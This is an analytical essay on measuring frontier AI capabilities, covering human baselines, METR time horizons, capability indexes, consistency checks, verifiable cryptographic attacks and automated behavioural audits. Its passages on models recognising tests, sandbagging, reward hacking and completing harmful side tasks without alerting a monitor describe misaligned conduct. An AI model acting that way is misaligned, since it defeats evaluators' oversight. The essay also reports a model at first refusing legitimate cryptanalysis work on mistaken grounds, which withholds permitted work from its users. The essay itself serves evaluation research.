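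A dangerous-capability test can give a valid result even when the model recognises it, provided the model complies and makes a full effort. Helpful-only versions of the model and further training can achieve this, as long as somebody can supply good demonstrations or score the attempts. Propensity tests have no such alternative to realism, so improvements in models' ability to recognise tests undermine them more.

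## Human baselines and where they run out

Even when a model makes a full effort on a test, its score means little until evaluators know how well people do on the same task. Claude Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 on Anthropic's virology questions is very high compared with the experts' average of 0.221, though the same score would be mediocre on a school exam.

A human baseline also connects a score to a threat. Many threat models assume that attackers lack expertise and can't easily recruit experts. If a model performs as well as those experts, their scarcity protects people much less.

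### How evaluators collect a baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that developers disclose the number of participants in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. Any of these details can change the comparison. For example, an "expert" could be a doctoral student or the head of a laboratory. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard and found that the reports gave many of the details inconsistently and left out a few.

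METR has documented its software baselines in much more detail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Most participants were outside professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. On the main set of tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the models, while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other participants. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, they could drop tasks they were making no progress on, and METR mostly cut them off after eight hours.

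About 460 attempts at this set of tasks yielded 286 usable successes. METR estimates how long a task takes from the successes alone. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explained that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But ignoring failures can make a task look too short. If two people give up after eight hours and a third finishes in three, METR records a three-hour task, even though most people would need far longer.

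Another bias works in the opposite direction, because METR's participants start each task without the background knowledge of someone who does similar work every day. When METR gave contractors some real problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a capable newcomer two hours, and an insider might finish it in minutes.

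The right human baseline depends on the threat. An outside hacker knows little about the target's systems, so a skilled person who is new to those systems is a reasonable baseline. A company that wants to know whether a model could replace its own AI researchers should compare the model with those researchers.

### From completion times to a time horizon

METR uses the times people take to complete tasks to calculate models' time horizons. A model's 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it has an even chance of success. The model usually takes much less time than a person on the tasks it completes.

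METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the product is 64 and its cube root is 4, so the task is 4 hours long. The ordinary average would be higher, at 4.7 hours, because it gives more weight to the slowest person. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would make its task lengths about 25% longer.

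The model then attempts each task several times, and METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the task's length. METR fits h and β to the model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as lengthening it from 10 hours to 20.

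Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.8 each time task length doubles. A 64-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.6), or about 17%. The same curve gives 31% for a 32-hour task, 69% for an 8-hour task and 83% for a 4-hour task. The assumed slope is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.7.

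A 17% chance of success on 64-hour tasks is an average, and the model's chance can vary from task to task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon (those that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours), always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a 16-hour horizon might therefore complete a few 64-hour tasks reliably. If one of those tasks is a dangerous cyberattack, evaluators would get little warning from the horizon.

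### How precise the horizon is

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This growth rate is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

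The growth rate is enough to forecast roughly when models will reach some level, but a developer deciding whether a particular model has crossed a capability threshold needs to know that model's level.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the human times. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual completion times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When no usable human time exists, a researcher or outside expert estimates one, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks in METR's suite of 228 rely on such estimates. The proportion is much higher for long tasks, which matter most for telling the strongest models apart. When METR (2026) released the suite in January, it had measured human times for only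 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

Reasonable changes to the analysis can shift a horizon considerably, as these examples show.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Count failed human attempts | 28–47% longer | ErnestScribbler |
| Correct for noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% shorter for the strongest models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is plausible | METR |
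| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models | METR |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6, little change for most models | METR |

These effects partly cancel out, and most are smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which METR puts at about a factor of two in each direction. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models were in 2025. A developer that happened to train its model on similar problems could have lengthened the model's horizon without improving its general ability by a comparable amount.

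### What the horizon leaves out

Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and compared it with the time humans took. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that tasks longer than 30 hours will follow the pattern seen in shorter tasks.

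Horizons also vary greatly between fields. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software, partly because models perceived images poorly. A long software horizon therefore doesn't show that a model is equally capable in biology.

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered models' success rate by about eight percentage points.

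This may help explain why companies get lower figures when they measure their own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on a broader index and compared them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Which figure an evaluator should use again depends on the threat. Breaking into a computer has a clear goal and gives immediate feedback, so it is more like METR's tasks than like running a research programme.

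The 50% success rate is also an arbitrary standard, because people often fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with the human success rate at each task length, and projects that by this measure models will match people at all lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR has given little weight to its human success rates because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. A model could therefore reach "human level" partly because the people gave up, which is a serious problem for the proposal.

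### When the tasks become too short

By early 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for METR's task suite to measure, since it has no task longer than 30 hours. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The tasks were no longer hard enough to show the limit of its ability.

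With so few hard tasks to constrain the fitted curve, better results on easy tasks could lower a model's estimated horizon. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and so extended it further into the long tasks. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

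METR responded by making harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested. The 16-hour limit therefore applied to one set of tasks, not to the whole method. But each extension requires longer tasks, which take people longer to complete.

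The cost of human baselines could grow quickly. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow about tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to about 270. Three people each completing the same 270-hour task would need more than 800 hours in total. The 2,529 hours of human work behind METR's original paper would cover three such tasks. The real cost would be higher, because some people would fail and evaluators would have to pay them too.

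If the same pace lasted two years, the horizon would reach about 2,700 hours. One person would need well over a year of full-time work to complete a task of that length, and AI models' horizons would grow more than tenfold in the meantime. Paying for more participants wouldn't make any of them finish sooner. This extrapolation is an illustration, not a forecast. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four reasonable statistical models fit METR's earlier results equally well but disagree strongly about the future.

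Evaluators could ask experts to estimate the times instead, as METR already does for most of its long tasks. That is much cheaper, but a fourfold error equals two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace. Estimates would probably be even less accurate for projects that nobody has timed.

Cotra questions whether time horizons will still make sense for tasks that take weeks. One person has to debug a failing test more or less alone, because each step depends on the last, but a month-long software project is often a collection of shorter tasks that several people can do in parallel. If every long project were like this, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size by working in teams, and evaluators wouldn't need 270-hour baselines. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take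 two months. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has suggested measuring the calendar time a large team would need. That might measure difficulty better, but timing a team would cost even more than timing one person.

### Tasks that people cannot do

Researchers cannot measure a human completion time for a task that nobody can complete, however much they spend. Kwa and colleagues confirmed that a person had finished each of their tasks at least once. This check is sensible because a task that nobody can finish may simply be broken, but it also excludes any task beyond human ability. A model that solved a problem no person could solve would have no position on the time-horizon scale, however dangerous the achievement was.

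People may also be the wrong comparison when they wouldn't do a task unaided. One of Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.1 involved predictions about capsids, the protein shells that enclose a virus's genetic material, and it had no human baseline. A specialist who needed such a prediction would probably use software or run an experiment, so a baseline would measure the specialist's tools as much as the specialist. The test can still measure accuracy by checking predictions against laboratory results, but it can't show how that accuracy compares with the expertise an attacker would otherwise need.

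When developers have no human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks them to explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible and to give another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models. Comparing a new model with earlier ones can show that it has improved, but not whether the improvement matters for the threat.

### Scores above the experts

Anthropic has a human baseline for the virology test, and people can do the task, but the comparison is no longer informative. When models scored around 0.2, the baseline helped evaluators notice that the models were reaching expert level. Evaluators can't use it to judge how much more dangerous a model would be if it scored 0.9.

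Beating experts on these questions also does not mean that a model can do an expert's job. Biologists, for example, gave Mythos 5.1 modest grades for uplift. The questions test one part of a virologist's work. Once a model is much better than people at that part, the danger depends mostly on the parts the test leaves out, such as planning a project and getting experiments to succeed.

Anthropic's RNA modelling and design test has a more informative baseline because its 57 human candidates had a range of scores, which let Anthropic compare Mythos 5.1 with the top performers as well as the average. But a later model that beat all 57 would not necessarily be better than the best people in the world. Evaluators could be 95% confident only that no more than about 5% of people from the same pool would do better, by the same rule that applies to a run of failed trials. In a field of 10,000 similar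 specialists, that could still be 500 people. To show that a model is superhuman in the strict sense, evaluators would have to persuade the very best specialists to take the test.

If a model beat every human specialist, comparing it with them would no longer show how much better it was. A model slightly better than every specialist and one far better would both rank first, although the second might find attacks that nobody had prepared for. Rankings also leave out speed, cost and the number of copies that can run at once. A thousand copies of a model only as good as one skilled hacker could attack a thousand targets at the same time. Some developers have already dropped AI-research tests that their models had saturated and that no longer helped distinguish one strong model from another.

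## Measuring ability without human comparison

Evaluators can score a model without a human baseline by checking its answers against the facts or against its own answers to related questions, by comparing it with other models, or by measuring its effects on the world. For example, they can test whether a stolen key opens a lock.

### Answers that are easy to check

Some problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. A program can verify every step of a formal proof, running an exploit on a test server shows whether it works, and timing new code shows whether it is faster. People can therefore confirm results from a model far more capable than they are.

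A good example is the attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way of proving that a message is authentic) designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key length. Finding it took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped it organise the work.

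HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in such a lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether one could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice. Two copies of the model investigated this approach. One rejected it too early, and the other worked out how to exploit it. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack reduced the expected computation needed to recover a key by a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million.

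Anyone can check this by generating a key and running Anthropic's code to see whether it recovers the key. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected running time of 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, acknowledges the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Larger versions of HAWK still require too much computation to attack, so the claim about them rests on mathematical analysis rather than a demonstration.

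The result is superhuman in the sense that the model found in 60 hours what reviewers had missed for two years. It is less clear that the attack was beyond every human, and Anthropic describes the work as comparable to that of top experts.

Even in cryptography, some results take a lot of work to check. Mythos Preview also found an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Nobody can run this attack, because it requires 2^105 chosen messages. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers who weren't cryptographers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. An attack on a weakened form of another cipher, LEA, runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, and Anthropic was much more confident in that one.

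Tasks like these can demonstrate an ability but not its limit. Mythos Preview initially refused to work on AES on the grounds that no improvement was possible. It needed several prompts to look for something new, so a tester who gave up after the first runs would have recorded a failure. Failure on an open problem is also ambiguous, unlike failure on an exam. If a model can't break a cipher, the model may be too weak or the cipher may be unbreakable. If the model succeeds, the tester still doesn't know how much harder a problem it could have solved.

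A check that is easy to run can also miss much of what matters. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. This is less of a problem for exploits, because an attacker only needs the exploit to work.

### Finding contradictions

When nobody knows the right answer, a tester can still look for answers that contradict each other. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, even though nobody can yet say which.

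Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. A consistency check has the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

where the x's are questions, f gives the model's answers, P is a relation between the questions and Q is the relation that must then hold between the correct answers. People have to be able to verify P and Q, but they don't have to be able to answer the questions.

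One study looked for inconsistent ratings in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns can't change who should win. Yet in 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move that reduced its own estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to zero. Giving the program eight times as much search cut the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Deliberately searching for bad positions found up to nine times more failures than random sampling, which suggests that testers of stronger models will have to do the same.

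Passing the checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself about whether an event will happen, but its answers carry no information. Improvement on one check also may not carry over to others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but serious contradictions between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

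A follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), measured inconsistency as the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. Some checks had a correlation above 0.9 with the accuracy of the forecasts, while others were not very informative. But adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks did not improve their performance on other checks or make them more accurate. A developer that trained its models to pass the checks might therefore make the checks uninformative.

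Consistency checks are more useful for judging whether a superhuman model is reliable than whether it is dangerous. The chess engine Leela evaluates positions inconsistently but still plays better than any human. Similarly, a model that helps with cyberattacks could make many errors that a tester can catch and still be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one success.

### Comparing models with each other

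Models can also take the place of people as the reference group. The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published the method behind it, which resembles the item response theory used to score school exams. It assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b is

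score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and the slope α is how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%, and a model two units more capable scores 88%.

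A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take. Evaluators can therefore replace a saturated benchmark without starting a new scale. The scale has no maximum, and its zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

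The index's precision depends on having benchmarks near a model's level. If nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the data can't distinguish a hard test from an extremely hard one, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If a model scores close to 100% on everything, its scores give a lower bound on its capability but no upper bound, so they can't rule out greater ability.

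Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. When Anthropic introduced it in April 2026, most of the benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, so the error bars were wide. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that contained 95% of the results.

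Anthropic reported a score of 161.98 for the later Mythos 5.1, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The interval extends almost twice as far above the estimate as below it, as one would expect if few tests were hard enough to show the model's limits. Such intervals reflect the choice among existing benchmarks, so they can't account for an ability that none of those benchmarks measures.

A general index can also hide a dangerous speciality. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. Even general models are uneven, and Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds this in Anthropic's models. Separate indexes for each field reduce the problem. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build exploits, so a high score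 there is better evidence of danger than a high general score.

### Questions that no model can answer yet

Item response theory can't be used to estimate how difficult a question is until some models get it right. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, tries to calculate difficulty in advance with C-test ONE, a test in which models continue sequences. One example is "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which lists Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The examiner generates the sequence from a rule, while the model has to infer the rule from the sequence. Inferring the rule is much harder, so a weak examiner can set questions for a stronger model.

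The difficulty of a question is

Kt(s | t) = min over p of [c(p | t) + log₂ τ(p | t)]

where t is the visible part of the sequence and s is its continuation. The variable p is a hint in ordinary language that enables a small reference model to produce the continuation. The cost c is the length of the hint in bits, and it is higher if the reference model finds the wording improbable. The number of tokens that the reference model processes to get the answer is τ. If the cheapest hint costs 40 bits and takes 1,024 tokens, the question has a difficulty of 50 bits, because log₂ 1,024 is 10. Each additional bit doubles the effort that a systematic search for the rule would take. The measure comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, who used it to describe such searches.

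Questions also need a single defensible answer, so the test would reject "a, b, b, c, c". The rule "write the nth letter n times" gives c next, but "write a once and every later letter twice" gives d, and neither rule is much simpler. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap model, wrote 151 candidate questions, and 51 passed every filter with a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 as the reference model.

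Hernández-Orallo gave the test to 12 models. Difficulty and success had a correlation of −0.79. For the ten models with an ECI value, the test's measure of ability had a correlation of 0.76 with ECI. According to the fitted curve, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a success rate above two-thirds for questions up to 129 bits and below one-third from 190 bits upwards. The hardest question had a difficulty of 380 bits, so the scale has room for much stronger models.

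However, Hernández-Orallo notes that this upper range contains few questions. Some of them may be easier than their ratings suggest, because the search may have missed a smaller hint. The ratings also depend on the reference model. With a smaller version of Qwen3 as the reference, only 32 questions could be certified, and they tended to be rated as harder. All the questions are sequences, written in English and drawn mostly from Western culture. Nobody has established how many bits of ability a model would need to plan a cyberattack, so the test can track general ability past the human range but can't be used to determine when a model becomes dangerous.

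### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain on its index should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. The objection is that benchmark scores can rank models by capability but can't measure the gaps between them. In the formula, scores of 50%, 73% and 88% are equally far apart only because of the curve chosen. A different S-shaped curve might fit the data about as well and keep the models in roughly the same order, but it would change the distances between them. Psychologists have argued about the same problem in intelligence tests for decades.

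The choice of scale can change the apparent shape of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved roughly linearly on their capability scale, by about 0.55 units a year. They also found that this scale closely tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so the same progress corresponds to time horizons that grow exponentially, 7.6-fold a year. If the time horizon itself were the true measure of ability, any model that doubled the record would have added as much ability as all earlier progress combined, which is hard to believe.

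New benchmarks can distort a trend too, because people design them with current models in mind. Many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the time developers introduced reasoning models in 2024. Some of the apparent acceleration since then may be due to the change in tests.

Epoch AI accepts that other things people care about may not rise in step with its index, and it publishes curves that convert an index value back into expected scores on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures. This is some support for such scales, but those three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics and all rely on similar curves. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with tight limits on resources, showed no acceleration.

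Hernández-Orallo's more fundamental reply is that bits have a true zero and a unit defined by search effort, regardless of which models exist. This gives the intervals a meaning, but only as steps in the difficulty of finding rules, so a model with twice as many bits of ability isn't necessarily twice as good at anything else.

The objection matters less for capability thresholds than for trends. A developer needs only an ordering of ability levels to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but measuring the speed of progress requires meaningful intervals between those levels. Anthropic, for example, estimated that progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times faster in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, depending on where it divided the trend. A different scale could also have changed the estimate.

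### Counting discoveries

If AI systems have become much better at some kind of work, the results may show up in public records. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for sudden increases in the rate of discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. The clearest increase was in the discovery of software vulnerabilities.

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026, up to the date shown | Share of the 2026 total credited to AI |
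|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | At least 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 1.3% |

AI may have contributed to many discoveries that don't credit it, but part of the increase could come from people searching harder because they fear AI-assisted attacks. By one count, the number of known vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose by only 10%. Attacks often come months or years after disclosure, so the gap could still close.

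METR found that mathematics had probably accelerated, though the acceleration was harder to measure. Submissions in combinatorics to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but more papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge. Brand (2026) found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that papers on the server did not contain more results than before and that errors in theorems had not become rarer. METR therefore also checked well-known lists of open problems and found that AI had helped solve three of the problems by August. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude Fable helped refute with a counterexample.

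For algorithms, METR examined seven long-running records, including the strength of a chess program, the compression of a fixed sample of Wikipedia and the time needed to train a small language model. Progress had not clearly accelerated on any of them by August. But such a small sample can easily miss a breakthrough on another problem, and AI companies have reason to keep improvements to their own algorithms secret.

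These counts involve no test that a model could fail on purpose, and no fixed set of questions limits how high they can go. But they reflect spending and human skill as well as the models' ability, and they seldom show which model was responsible. They also arrive too late to inform release decisions. Evaluators can hardly rely on discoverers to publish the most dangerous discoveries, such as a more lethal virus.

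### Dangerous abilities without a cheap check

Writing exploits is unusual among dangerous capabilities because a program can check the result in minutes. A plan to gain control of a company or a government might take years to succeed or fail, luck would affect the outcome, and nobody could rerun history to see whether a different plan would have worked better. Consistency checks can find contradictions in the forecasts behind a plan, though a plan can still be bad even if its forecasts are consistent. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on forecasts about events up to 2028, which testers can run without waiting for the outcomes.

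Persuasion is easier to measure, since researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after they talk to a model. These trials take time and need new participants for each new model. They also can't safely test the cases that matter most, such as whether a model could persuade an engineer to sabotage a power station, and success at changing someone's view of a tax policy is poor evidence of whether it could.

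For laboratory work, the only decisive check is an experiment. Testers can sometimes run the experiments in advance. Anthropic's capsid test for Mythos 5.1 used unpublished data on whether each of 1,000 modified shells, of a kind that doesn't cause disease, had assembled correctly. The test used a specialised protein model as the baseline instead of humans, and Mythos 5.1 beat a simple use of that model by reasoning alone. But testers can only use the stored data to check predictions about those 1,000 shells. If a model invents something new, somebody has to make it to test it, and no responsible tester will make a new pathogen to find out whether it spreads.

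Anthropic calls such tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators of the ability to design new biological sequences. It describes the research needed for a novel biological weapon as open-ended and difficult to verify, so it relied heavily on human experts to judge whether Mythos 5.1 could do that research. This assessment therefore depends on human judgement, which the other methods were supposed to avoid.

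Models may also improve more slowly at tasks that can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI points out that developers can use automatic checks to train models as well as to test them, and that the acceleration it found was in fields where such checks exist. If this pattern holds, models will tend to develop the hardest-to-measure abilities later. But skills learned on checkable tasks may transfer to tasks that are hard to check, and evaluators would then have no easy way to notice.

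## AI systems as evaluators

Evaluators increasingly use AI systems for parts of their work, because human experts are slow and expensive and can't always follow what the strongest models do. How reliable the results are depends on which parts the AI systems do.

A model can write the test questions, as Gemini 3.6 Flash did for Hernández-Orallo's sequence test. Faulty questions do little harm, because a program or a person can discard them before anyone uses them. Elicitation is also fairly safe to automate. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could complete harmful side tasks without alerting a monitor, it ran an automated search for the prompts that made each model stealthiest. In one set of tests, the search markedly raised the success rates of Mythos 5.1 and all but one of the comparison models. Evaluators don't have to trust such a search, because a better prompt produces a higher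 score. A poor search is harder to notice, because the score stays low.

Investigating, grading and reading transcripts are riskier jobs to give to AI systems, because people can check what a model reports but can't easily tell what it left out. An investigator decides what to look into next, so it can miss a problem by never examining it. A grader decides whether an answer counts as a success, so its errors make the score wrong. A transcript reader checks finished runs for cheating or sandbagging.

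### Anthropic's automated behavioural audit

Anthropic's automated behavioural audit combines several of these jobs. Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions on each model it tests, based on a largely handwritten list of about 2,100 scenarios. The scenarios include requests for harmful help, opportunities to misbehave and ordinary use.

In each session, an investigator model receives a scenario and probes the target, the model under test. The investigator can write the target's instructions, play the user, and invent tools and their results. It can also connect the target to a real but isolated computer. If one approach fails, the investigator can rewind the conversation and try another, so a session may contain dozens of conversations. A judge model then scores the target's behaviour on several dozen qualities, from flattery to self-preservation. Petri, the tool that Souly and colleagues adapted,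 divides the roles in the same way, and Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

The judge scores nearly every session on every quality, even when the quality is irrelevant. For example, it checks a conversation about personal finance for political propaganda. The average scores therefore depend on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5.

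The audit tests propensity more than capability. A model that could design a pathogen but refused every request would get a perfect score, even on qualities that sound like dangerous capabilities, such as "biological weapons uplift". Anthropic says that when scores are as low as they were for Mythos 5.1, categories such as cooperation with misuse largely measure how willing a model is to give slight help, not how dangerous that help would be.

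Anthropic lists seven blind spots in the audit, including very long tasks, groups of models working together, languages other than English, and realism. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) examined realism in audits for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Giving the investigator real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the "realism win rate", a measure of how hard the transcripts are to distinguish from real use, from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier results, although the improved transcripts were still far from perfect imitations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against evaluation awareness and 70 new scenarios.

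Anthropic also tried using a model as a reviewer. It gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft left out anything important. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but noted that its list of blind spots omitted some known gaps, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could characterise behaviours that rare. Even if a behaviour never appeared in 4,100 representative sessions, it could still occur in about 700 of every million conversations.

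Mythos 5 was also the judge in this audit, and it shared the role of investigator with a helpful-only version of itself. A problem that Mythos 5 tends to overlook could therefore have gone unnoticed in the investigation, the scoring and the review.

### Models that attack each other's answers

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes critique-resilient benchmarking, a way to grade answers when nobody has an answer key. An answer counts as correct if no other model can convincingly show a specific mistake in it. People settle only narrow disputes, such as whether a counterexample refutes one step of a proof, so they don't have to understand the whole answer.

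In the procedure, a model writes a question and answers it, and every other model then looks for faults in both. If a complaint about either holds up, the question is dropped. This stops models from setting problems that are impossible or that they can't solve themselves.

Next, another model attempts the question. The author either accepts the answer or files a complaint that points to an error or to a gap that makes the answer impossible to check. The two models can debate the complaint for up to five turns each. The remaining models then vote on it, and if they aren't unanimous, a person decides. The answering model wins if the author accepts its answer or the complaint fails. It loses if the complaint succeeds or if it can't answer.

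The results feed into a formula much like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

P(the answer survives) = σ(β − α − δ)

Here β is the answering model's strength, α is the author's skill at setting hard but solvable questions, and δ is how much harder a particular question is than the author's others. Nobody has to rate the questions' difficulty in advance.

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on 352 mathematics questions. The models produced 2,464 answers to each other's questions. The human adjudicators all had a master's degree or PhD in mathematics or computer science, and they needed about 90 hours in total. The resulting scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions. Scores fitted to some of the questions also predicted 92% of the outcomes on others, compared with 65% for a simple baseline.

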